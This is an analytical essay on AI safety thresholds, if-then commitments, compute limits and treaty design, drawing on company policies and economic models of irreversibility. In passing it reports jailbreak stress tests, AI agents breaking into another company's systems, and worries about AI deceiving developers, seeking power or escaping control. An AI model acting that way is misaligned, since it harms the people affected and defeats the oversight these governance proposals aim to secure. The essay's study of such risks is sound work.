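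The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment people might have made in 2020 to pause development if AI shows "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that AI models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause. This is a poor trigger because a model too weak to hurt anybody could set it off in an experiment. The post is more persuasive about how people get used to each new capability, which makes it easy to move a trigger that nobody wrote down.

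### A common minimum for cyberattacks

If each company writes its own trigger, a competitor can choose a weaker one and put pressure on the rest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check, with companies free to set stricter ones. The project, coordinated by the French safety group CeSIA, compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

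One method estimates how much damage AI adds for each kind of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average damage, then subtracts the damage expected without AI. It then adjusts the result for who can use the model, since a model anyone can download exposes the world to more harm than one only vetted customers can reach.

The researchers estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion to a baseline of about $500 billion a year in cybercrime without AI. They compare this increase with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophic AI risk, although that law refers to a single incident. To keep the increase below $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. These figures are illustrative.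 The baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, most of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders.

Under the proposed trigger, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The rule has to specify the budget because models get further when they can work for longer. The trigger does not depend on the dollar figures.

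| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

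A single lucky run would be enough to activate Anterola and colleagues' trigger, although they wanted to prevent this. The trigger applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but with the method they chose, one success raises the lower end above zero.

The number of runs is therefore as much a part of the threshold as the token budget. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs and 92% in fifty. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number in advance but do not say what it should be.

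The proposed common trigger would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act on their April models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own cyber threshold, added safeguards and started a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber category, so any precautions under it were voluntary.

Both models had passed this threshold three months before the paper appeared. The threshold could still bind developers that are catching up, but the leading developers would need a higher one. Anterola and colleagues suggest two further levels, one for models that find new vulnerabilities on their own and one for models that break into well-defended systems, but they don't give a number for either.

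### A trigger for faster AI research

Nobody can estimate the harm from AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI has no precedent and could worsen many other dangers. Anterola and colleagues instead use the speed of improvement as the trigger, proposing that a developer must act if its models improve at least five times faster than their past trend for at least three months.

OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own numerical thresholds for faster AI progress. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of normal progress in one, with AI plausibly the main reason. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of extra progress, since OpenAI's would yield 15 months of progress in three and Anthropic's 24 months in 12. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to progress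 "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either threshold.

To measure progress, they use a capability index that combines many benchmarks. If a model scores C₂ at time t₂ and an earlier one from the same company scored C₁ at time t₁, the rate is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The developer crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the rate in a fixed earlier period and the two models are at least three months apart.

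Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The trend from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's models were therefore improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the earlier rate.

But the two company thresholds are equivalent only over those exact periods. A developer that improved at four times its trend rate for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times the amount in either company's threshold, without reaching the common trigger. Even 2.7 times the trend rate would meet Anthropic's threshold if it lasted a year and AI was plausibly the main reason. A rule that counted extra months of progress over any period would close this gap.

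The measurement also comes late, because it covers the progress that led to a model, and the danger lies in what that model contributes to developing the next one. A company could lower its measured rate of progress by postponing a release, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to see results before release.

### Why biology has no number yet

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons already have similar wording. Each roughly describes a model that gives significant help to people with limited training or resources. But Anterola and colleagues could not turn this shared language into a threshold.

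Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cyberattack risk because criminals attack computers all the time. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to measure their frequency, success rate or typical death toll, so estimates of that risk have to come from experts' opinions about attacks that have never happened.

Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so help with an easy stage raises it little. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and then a 0.1% chance of completing the rest. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance from 0.05% to 0.1%. Help that raised the chance of completing the rest to 1% would raise the overall chance to 0.5%.

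Most tests cover the stages that depend on knowledge. On one virology test, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test doesn't measure how much the models help with the manual and physical stages. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the 2 that Anthropic had set as a signal. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials to check.

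Anterola and colleagues describe a usable threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the odds of success at each difficult stage, and researchers would combine the estimates in simulations that reflect the experts' uncertainty. The threshold would be met if the overall chance of success at least doubled in a tenth of the simulations, provided that the improvement came from the difficult stages. Nobody has collected those estimates. For now, governments could sign a treaty that uses the companies' wording on biology and still disagree about whether each model meets it.

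### If the safeguards are not ready

Some of the safeguards these triggers require do not exist yet. In 2024, users could still get language models to break their own rules with certain patterns of dialogue, and the Carnegie Endowment primer called reliable refusal an open problem. For AI research, Karnofsky would like to see a widely accepted plan for detecting and preventing AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, but he describes the science behind such a plan as young.

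If a model reaches the trigger before the safeguards are ready, the promise requires a pause of unknown length. In the example of the two governments, restraint brings a benefit of 30 when the danger is real, against a loss of 10. If the safeguards take so long that the loss rises to 40, both governments would rather continue even though the danger is real, and each has a reason to conclude that the test was flawed.

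A commitment can make developers less likely to reach a threshold without safeguards ready, because it gives them a deadline. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire heavily to be ready for its next safety level in time. A deadline helps only if the policy states what the developer must have ready. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but let the company choose among them when a model reached a threshold, when a weak choice is most tempting.

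### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and drafts a treaty with a two-stage trigger. A compute threshold determines which models need close inspection, and the inspection determines whether development may continue.

National AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. The proposals in the review begin regulation at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure its development paused.

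The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. Its designers think it would be pointless without the United States and China. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. Governments would track AI chips and allow inspections, possibly by an international body.

Under the treaty text, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments must stop development only if the institutes determine that it does. Many models will fall between these two requirements. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so an honest tester might never be convinced and might also be unable to show any danger. Requiring governments to stop development in such cases would halt nearly all large projects, but allowing it to continue would mean the treaty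 rarely stopped anything.

Scholefield and colleagues also note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, so each government would have to trust its rival's assessment of the rival's own models. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

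A shorter version of the proposal let the institutes decide when AI comes too close to escaping control. One reader objected in the comments on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) that this postponed the crucial details. The objection is fair, but governments that cannot agree on a threshold today may still agree on who should set it, and the institutes could revise it without a new treaty. Governments would then argue about who appoints the institutes' staff.

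### Who may change the threshold

Lawmakers have already delegated this kind of decision within their own borders. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The ozone treaty's cut to 50% had a similar default. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is harmless. An error in the threshold therefore matters less, because the threshold determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the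 first argument.

American attempts have been less durable. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and told the Secretary of Commerce to keep it up to date, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise its threshold, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, lets the state's technology department recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

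Delegation works within the EU because Parliament and the member governments accept the Commission's authority and can still block its decisions. The United States and China share no such body. They could copy the procedure by letting a technical panel propose a new threshold that takes effect unless members object. But if either government could block the change alone, the procedure would differ little from an ordinary vote. It would make a difference only if both had to object to block a change, and the country leading in AI would have the most reason to refuse that rule.

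### What companies did with their promises

Companies have made if-then commitments since 2023, so their conduct is some evidence of whether such promises last. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 published safety policies. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

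The early versions were strict as written. The Carnegie Endowment primer reports that Anthropic promised to pause release and development as needed to keep its commitments. OpenAI's framework rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated "high" or lower.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic described safety as "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind also says in its policy that its measures protect society only if other companies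 provide similar protection.

The new policy also dropped the cyber category. Anthropic had earlier said that the right threshold for cyberattacks was unclear, and Anterola and colleagues criticize the company for removing the category without settling the question. They warn that when one company weakens a trigger, the others face pressure to do the same. California's law does little to prevent this, because it penalizes developers for violating their own policies, and a commitment can't be violated once it has been withdrawn.

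Anthropic's change can be read as a company abandoning a promise when keeping it became burdensome, or as one admitting that a pause by a single developer achieves little. If each developer would pause if it trusted the others to pause too, they face a coordination game, and an agreement may be enough. If each would rather continue while the others paused, they face a prisoners' dilemma, and the agreement needs penalties. Anthropic's stated reason is the disadvantage of pausing alone, which exists in both cases.

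OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks led to action in 2026. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the threshold. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

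OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers may use Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released such a model only if safeguards had lowered its risk by two levels. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Models at the High level need these safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. If the restrictions work, the company has kept its promise. Critics can fairly object that a level once associated with stopping development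 now leads to limits on access, and that outsiders have no agreed standard for judging those limits.

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. These delays came soon after its agents broke into another company's systems, so it is hard to attribute them to the threshold alone. None of this shows that a company will stop for a year because of a test result.

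The companies' record is weak evidence of how governments would behave under a treaty. Each company wrote its promise alone, could change it at any time and got nothing from its rivals in return. A treaty would bind the rivals too, which answers Anthropic's stated objection. It would also have a notice period, and governments can penalize developers in their own countries. But a government may have military reasons to continue development, and the parties would have to enforce the treaty themselves.

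A trigger seems most likely to work when it requires measures developers can take without stopping development, such as restricting who may use a model or protecting its weights. These measures make sense against criminals and terrorists, but they do much less to reassure a rival government. If a US developer restricted its model, for example, China would have little reason to feel safer, because the model would still exist and the US government might be among the few with full access to it.

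## AI limits set before the danger is known

Governments could set a limit on AI systems now, without knowing whether systems beyond it would do harm, and lift it once they have good evidence of safety. If an obligation instead applies only once there is evidence of danger, developers may continue until somebody finds that evidence. The main argument for setting the limit first is that a government can drop an unnecessary limit later but can't recall a widely copied model.

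### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, 1974) worked out when it is better to postpone an irreversible step. The standard example is building on a wilderness, which people can put off until next year but can't undo.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model that anyone can copy. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer publish one. Publication brings a benefit of 4 this year. From next year, it brings a further 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 12 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 40%. Publishing now is worth 5.2 on average (4 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12), which is better than never publishing.

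But suppose researchers will find out by next year whether the model is dangerous. A government that waits loses this year's 4 and then allows publication only if the model is harmless, which is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. Waiting is therefore better, even for a risk-neutral government that expects publication to do more good than harm.

The result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the government could withdraw the model after bad news, publishing now would bring 4 and then 6, so there would be no reason to wait. If no news were coming, waiting would be worth only 1.2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12), and publishing now would be better. The prospect of news raises the value of waiting by 4.8, from 1.2 to 6. Arrow and Fisher called this increase quasi-option value.

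### Restraint can be irreversible too

Companies have a similar reason to postpone spending. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can often wait for better information before investing. Restraint also requires investment. If holding the model back requires an inspection system that costs 1 and has no other use, waiting is worth only 5, and the government should allow publication now. A long halt might also leave data centers idle and break up research teams that would take years to reassemble.

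The prospect of learning more can justify doing less now. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and prevents a loss of 10 that has a 40% chance of occurring. A government that will learn nothing more should buy it, because the expected loss without it is 4. But if the government will find out in time whether the loss is coming, and can still buy the safeguard then for 4, it should wait. There is only a 40% chance that it will need the safeguard, so the expected cost of waiting is 1.6. If a late safeguard would work only half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises to 3.6, and the government should buy now.

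Economists have found both effects in climate policy. In Kolstad and Ulph's summary of this work, Ulph and Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning justifies a looser emissions policy now in the most standard climate model. Kolstad reached a similar conclusion in 1996, after accounting for how hard it is to reverse both greenhouse gases and spending on emission controls. The direction of the effect depends partly on people's attitudes to risk, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich examined in 2000. Being able to adapt to a warmer climate also weakens the case for acting early.

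*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favorable to caution. It concludes that irreversibility justifies preserving flexibility in more cases than economists had recognized, though not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

The original argument is strongest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. It is weaker for deciding how much a government should spend on security this year, because the government can usually spend more next year. How strongly it applies to a training limit depends on whether governments could still control a dangerous system after someone has trained it.

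### Learning by waiting

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, mainly because they differ in their assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn by waiting.

In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using it in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors couldn't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main example, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

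A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain this year is greater than

μλη × (the long-run loss from being unable to switch back)

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Waiting lowers μ, and the gain from adopting the new technology rises as it improves relative to the old one. The sectors with the least to lose therefore adopt it first.

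Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. Applying their formula to each year shows that no sector should adopt it until about year 18, and only 29% should have done so by year 30.

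If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The first sectors should start around year 9, but only 14% should have adopted it by year 30. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse because the damage grows with capability. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less.

This result depends on how the model discounts the future. At the example's 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a total present value of about 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the value the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

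In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Governments could tax each sector's use of the technology, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

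### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people find out about harm by using AI. In his two-period model, harm is more likely to show up in the first period if more of the economy uses AI. He compares this with "lab learning", where researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting the technology.

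The following example applies his model to invented numbers. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage of 3. The future counts as much as the present. Under lab learning, researchers have an even chance of discovering any harm before the second period. The last two columns show how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

| How people learn | Can they stop using AI later? | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
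|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 58% | 46% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain slips.)

If people can stop using AI later, they should adopt it despite a 35% chance of harm. They expect to lose 0.05 in the first period but gain 0.65 in the second, because by then they will know whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. If they can't stop, learning by use makes an optimistic government more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one less cautious. Learning in the lab is never a reason to adopt AI sooner.

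Gans's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. He argues that laboratory tests work better when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory as inside it, as many drugs and building materials do. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how people change their behavior. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, in Project Syndicate, recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

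If an AI system might escape human control, using it widely would be an unacceptable way to find out how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also does not quite fit a limit on training. In their model, a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so people learn from every year without one. But if governments stop developers from training a more capable AI system, years without a disaster are no evidence that the system would have been safe. Researchers would have to produce that evidence by studying weaker systems or proving something about the stronger ones.

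A regulator may not know how learning about the danger will work, or whether to believe what developers report. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that, under this uncertainty, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments can give the best guaranteed result. A limit on training compute resembles the quota. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, and use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

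### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would stop developers from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how the United States and China would lead it. The treaty's main tool is a compute threshold.

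| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration, approval in advance and monitoring |
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

People could keep using models trained before the agreement. The parties could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. To enforce the limits, governments would locate AI chips and monitor every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

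The limit is low. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much.

MIRI's team gives several reasons for setting the compute limit so low. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use in advance, but can find out what the model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but it is hard to predict how much that will improve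 its ability to do research or cause harm. The predictions also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving.

Current models might also be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices with biological weapons, which companies could not rule out. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance and concludes that the driver should brake hard.

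The comparison with a braking driver supports caution, but it doesn't show why the limit should be 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²³ or 10²⁵. A driver who brakes also loses only a few minutes, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that too low a limit would give up a huge amount of value. The institute calls its number a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and it expects negotiators to examine the number much more closely.

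The draft also depends on stopping training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe. After that, the proposal argues, governments would have to control the model's use as well, which requires more intrusive measures. It considered the leading models of the time not yet dangerous in this sense. Since then, OpenAI has classified Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. If governments adopted the draft now, its training limits alone would not restrict the use of Astra.

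### Why a fixed compute limit grows weaker

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. MIRI's team says newer data suggest a faster decline. At the slower rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after one year, allow a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit was set. After two years the figure would be 9 × 10²⁴, and after five years about 2.4 × 10²⁶.

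MIRI's team imagines the treaty taking effect in one to two years. The limit will already have started to become less effective by then, and developers might be able to match the original DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding it.

Monitoring would weaken too. After a little over four years at the same rate, a training run just below 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to declare, could match the most capable new model allowed on the first day. To keep capability constant for five years, the parties would have to lower the ban from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the current monitoring threshold, and the rules would cover smaller and smaller groups of chips.

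Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could weaken the limit before the parties noticed.

The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would allow only approved methods in the larger training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

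The draft itself describes restricting research as controversial and normally a bad idea. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because governments can count chips but can't easily detect ideas. If they reject the ban, they need to keep lowering the limit or accept that it will gain them only a few years.

### Deciding when to lift the limit

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and think the halt might have to last for decades.

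Finke looks more closely at relaxation conditions, which must be met before a limit goes up. He assumes a compute limit that the NATO countries and China have signed and that the parties would raise in steps. He judges each type of condition by four criteria, here in his order of importance:

1. Accuracy: does the condition track whether the danger has fallen, even when people try to manipulate it?
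2. Preservation of sovereignty: can a government still act on its own judgment?
3. Verifiability: can everyone tell whether somebody has met the condition?
4. Precedent: has something similar worked in an earlier treaty?

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for lifting the limit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
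| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Progress in preparedness gets the best grade for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. A council of experts could judge whether there has been enough progress, but governments would have to decide what to ask it. If they asked for the overall chance of human extinction, they might disagree with the answer or care more about a different danger. They could instead give the council a list of technical problems for researchers to solve.

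Even a narrow technical condition can be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded, but none of them did so in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its limit once a system passed the first test might have done so just before the system failed the second.

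The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high, because a year without incidents under the limit mostly provides evidence about the systems the limit allows. Finke makes a similar point, and adds that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. A global development project creates another problem, because a country whose participation is essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

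He recommends combining several of these types. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to accept them. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

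The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built leading AI data center took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### What if the parties never agree?

Finke doesn't explain what happens if one party wants the two-year extension and another refuses it. The agreement would presumably lapse, since it is supposed to end after five years. The limit would then expire without any evidence that the danger had fallen, even though Finke himself gives fixed time limits a low grade for accuracy.

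The default, which is what happens to a limit if negotiators don't reach an agreement, affects negotiations from the start. In a hypothetical case, two governments can agree on conditions for relaxing a limit, let it expire, or keep it in force.

| Outcome | Value to the eager government | Value to the cautious government |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed conditions | 3 | 4 |
| Limit expires | 5 | −10 |
| Limit stays in force | −2 | 6 |

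If the limit expires unless both governments agree otherwise, the eager government rejects the conditions, because it gets 5 without them and 3 with them. The cautious government would have to offer it at least 2 to accept. If the limit stays in force unless both agree otherwise, the cautious government rejects the conditions, because it gets 6 without them and 4 with them, and the eager government would have to offer it at least 2. In both cases, the conditions give the two governments the highest combined payoff.

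Letting the agreement expire therefore favors whoever expects to win the race that follows. That could be the United States, which Finke assumes is about seven months ahead of China, or a country that spends the five years building data centers. He warns that developers who expect the agreement to end would use the time to prepare. A limit on training would not stop them from accumulating chips, so the race might resume at a faster pace than before.

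Continuation, which Harstad recommends for climate treaties, would protect the cautious government but make the eager one less willing to sign. It would also be weaker here than in Harstad's model, because a member could still leave by claiming extraordinary events. Finke also suggests letting a subset of the members approve the conditions. That would prevent a single small state from blocking agreement, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a rule that lets other members decide without it.

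### The case against an early limit

Opponents of a limit can point to the benefits people would lose. Acemoglu and Lensman's examples assume that the new technology adds 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth. If a country lost all of that extra growth for ten years, its output would end up about 6% or 16% lower than otherwise. The actual loss might be smaller because people could keep using existing models, but it would grow the longer the limit lasted. The forbidden systems might also have helped researchers solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to do this might itself be dangerous, and that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble.

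A more serious objection is that a government could secretly break the limit and overtake those that obey it. A low limit is easier to break secretly because a training run that exceeds it needs few chips. By the MIRI team's figures, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousand could do it in about 12 days. The team says that monitoring clusters as small as 16 chips is probably unreliable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to choose between accepting the risk of a rival's secret project and ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

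Countries outside the treaty could also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years. The draft relies on export controls, sanctions and possibly stronger measures to hold other countries back. Those countries might fairly object that the two leading powers would keep their existing models while forbidding everyone else to train an equivalent. It would be hard to answer Pakistan's complaint that safety measures could become a way to deny technology.

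Whoever decides when to lift the limit would also have great power. Under the draft, the Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. If both had to agree to lift the restrictions, either could keep them in force worldwide. Governments would also gain new powers to track chips and researchers, which an authoritarian government could misuse. Barnett and Scher (2025) favor a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, but they rate the risk that it leads to a lasting harmful regime as medium.

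Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, superintelligence might leave one to ten people holding power. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. People who think it is decades away, or may never arrive, will instead compare the draft agreement's powers with those governments have now.

Governments could also build the laws, institutions and technology to halt AI development on demand, without yet halting it. Barnett and Scher call this an "Off Switch". Winter and Bullock similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. Quasi-option value is a better argument for building an off switch than for an immediate ban, because governments would give up much less by tracking chips than by forgoing the next generation of AI. But the ability to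 stop is of little use if governments don't recognize the danger in time, and if-then commitments have the same weakness.

### Who has to prove what

An if-then commitment requires the people who want restraint to show that a system is dangerous, so it risks letting a dangerous system through because nobody proved the danger. An early limit shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, at the risk of blocking a safe system because nobody could prove it was safe.

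An early limit has an advantage when developers hold most of the evidence, because a company that needs permission to proceed has more reason to pay for safety research and show outsiders the results than one that can continue until somebody finds a problem. But the limit also gives the company a reason to design its research to meet the written conditions for relaxing the limit, whether or not doing so makes its systems safer.

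Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. Building it is worth 10 if it is safe and causes X in harm if it is dangerous. For an if-then commitment, assume that tests catch half of the dangerous systems and give no false alarms. The expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.05X, or 9 − 0.05X. For an early limit, assume that developers can prove the safety of one safe system in three and never get a dangerous one approved. The expected result is 3.

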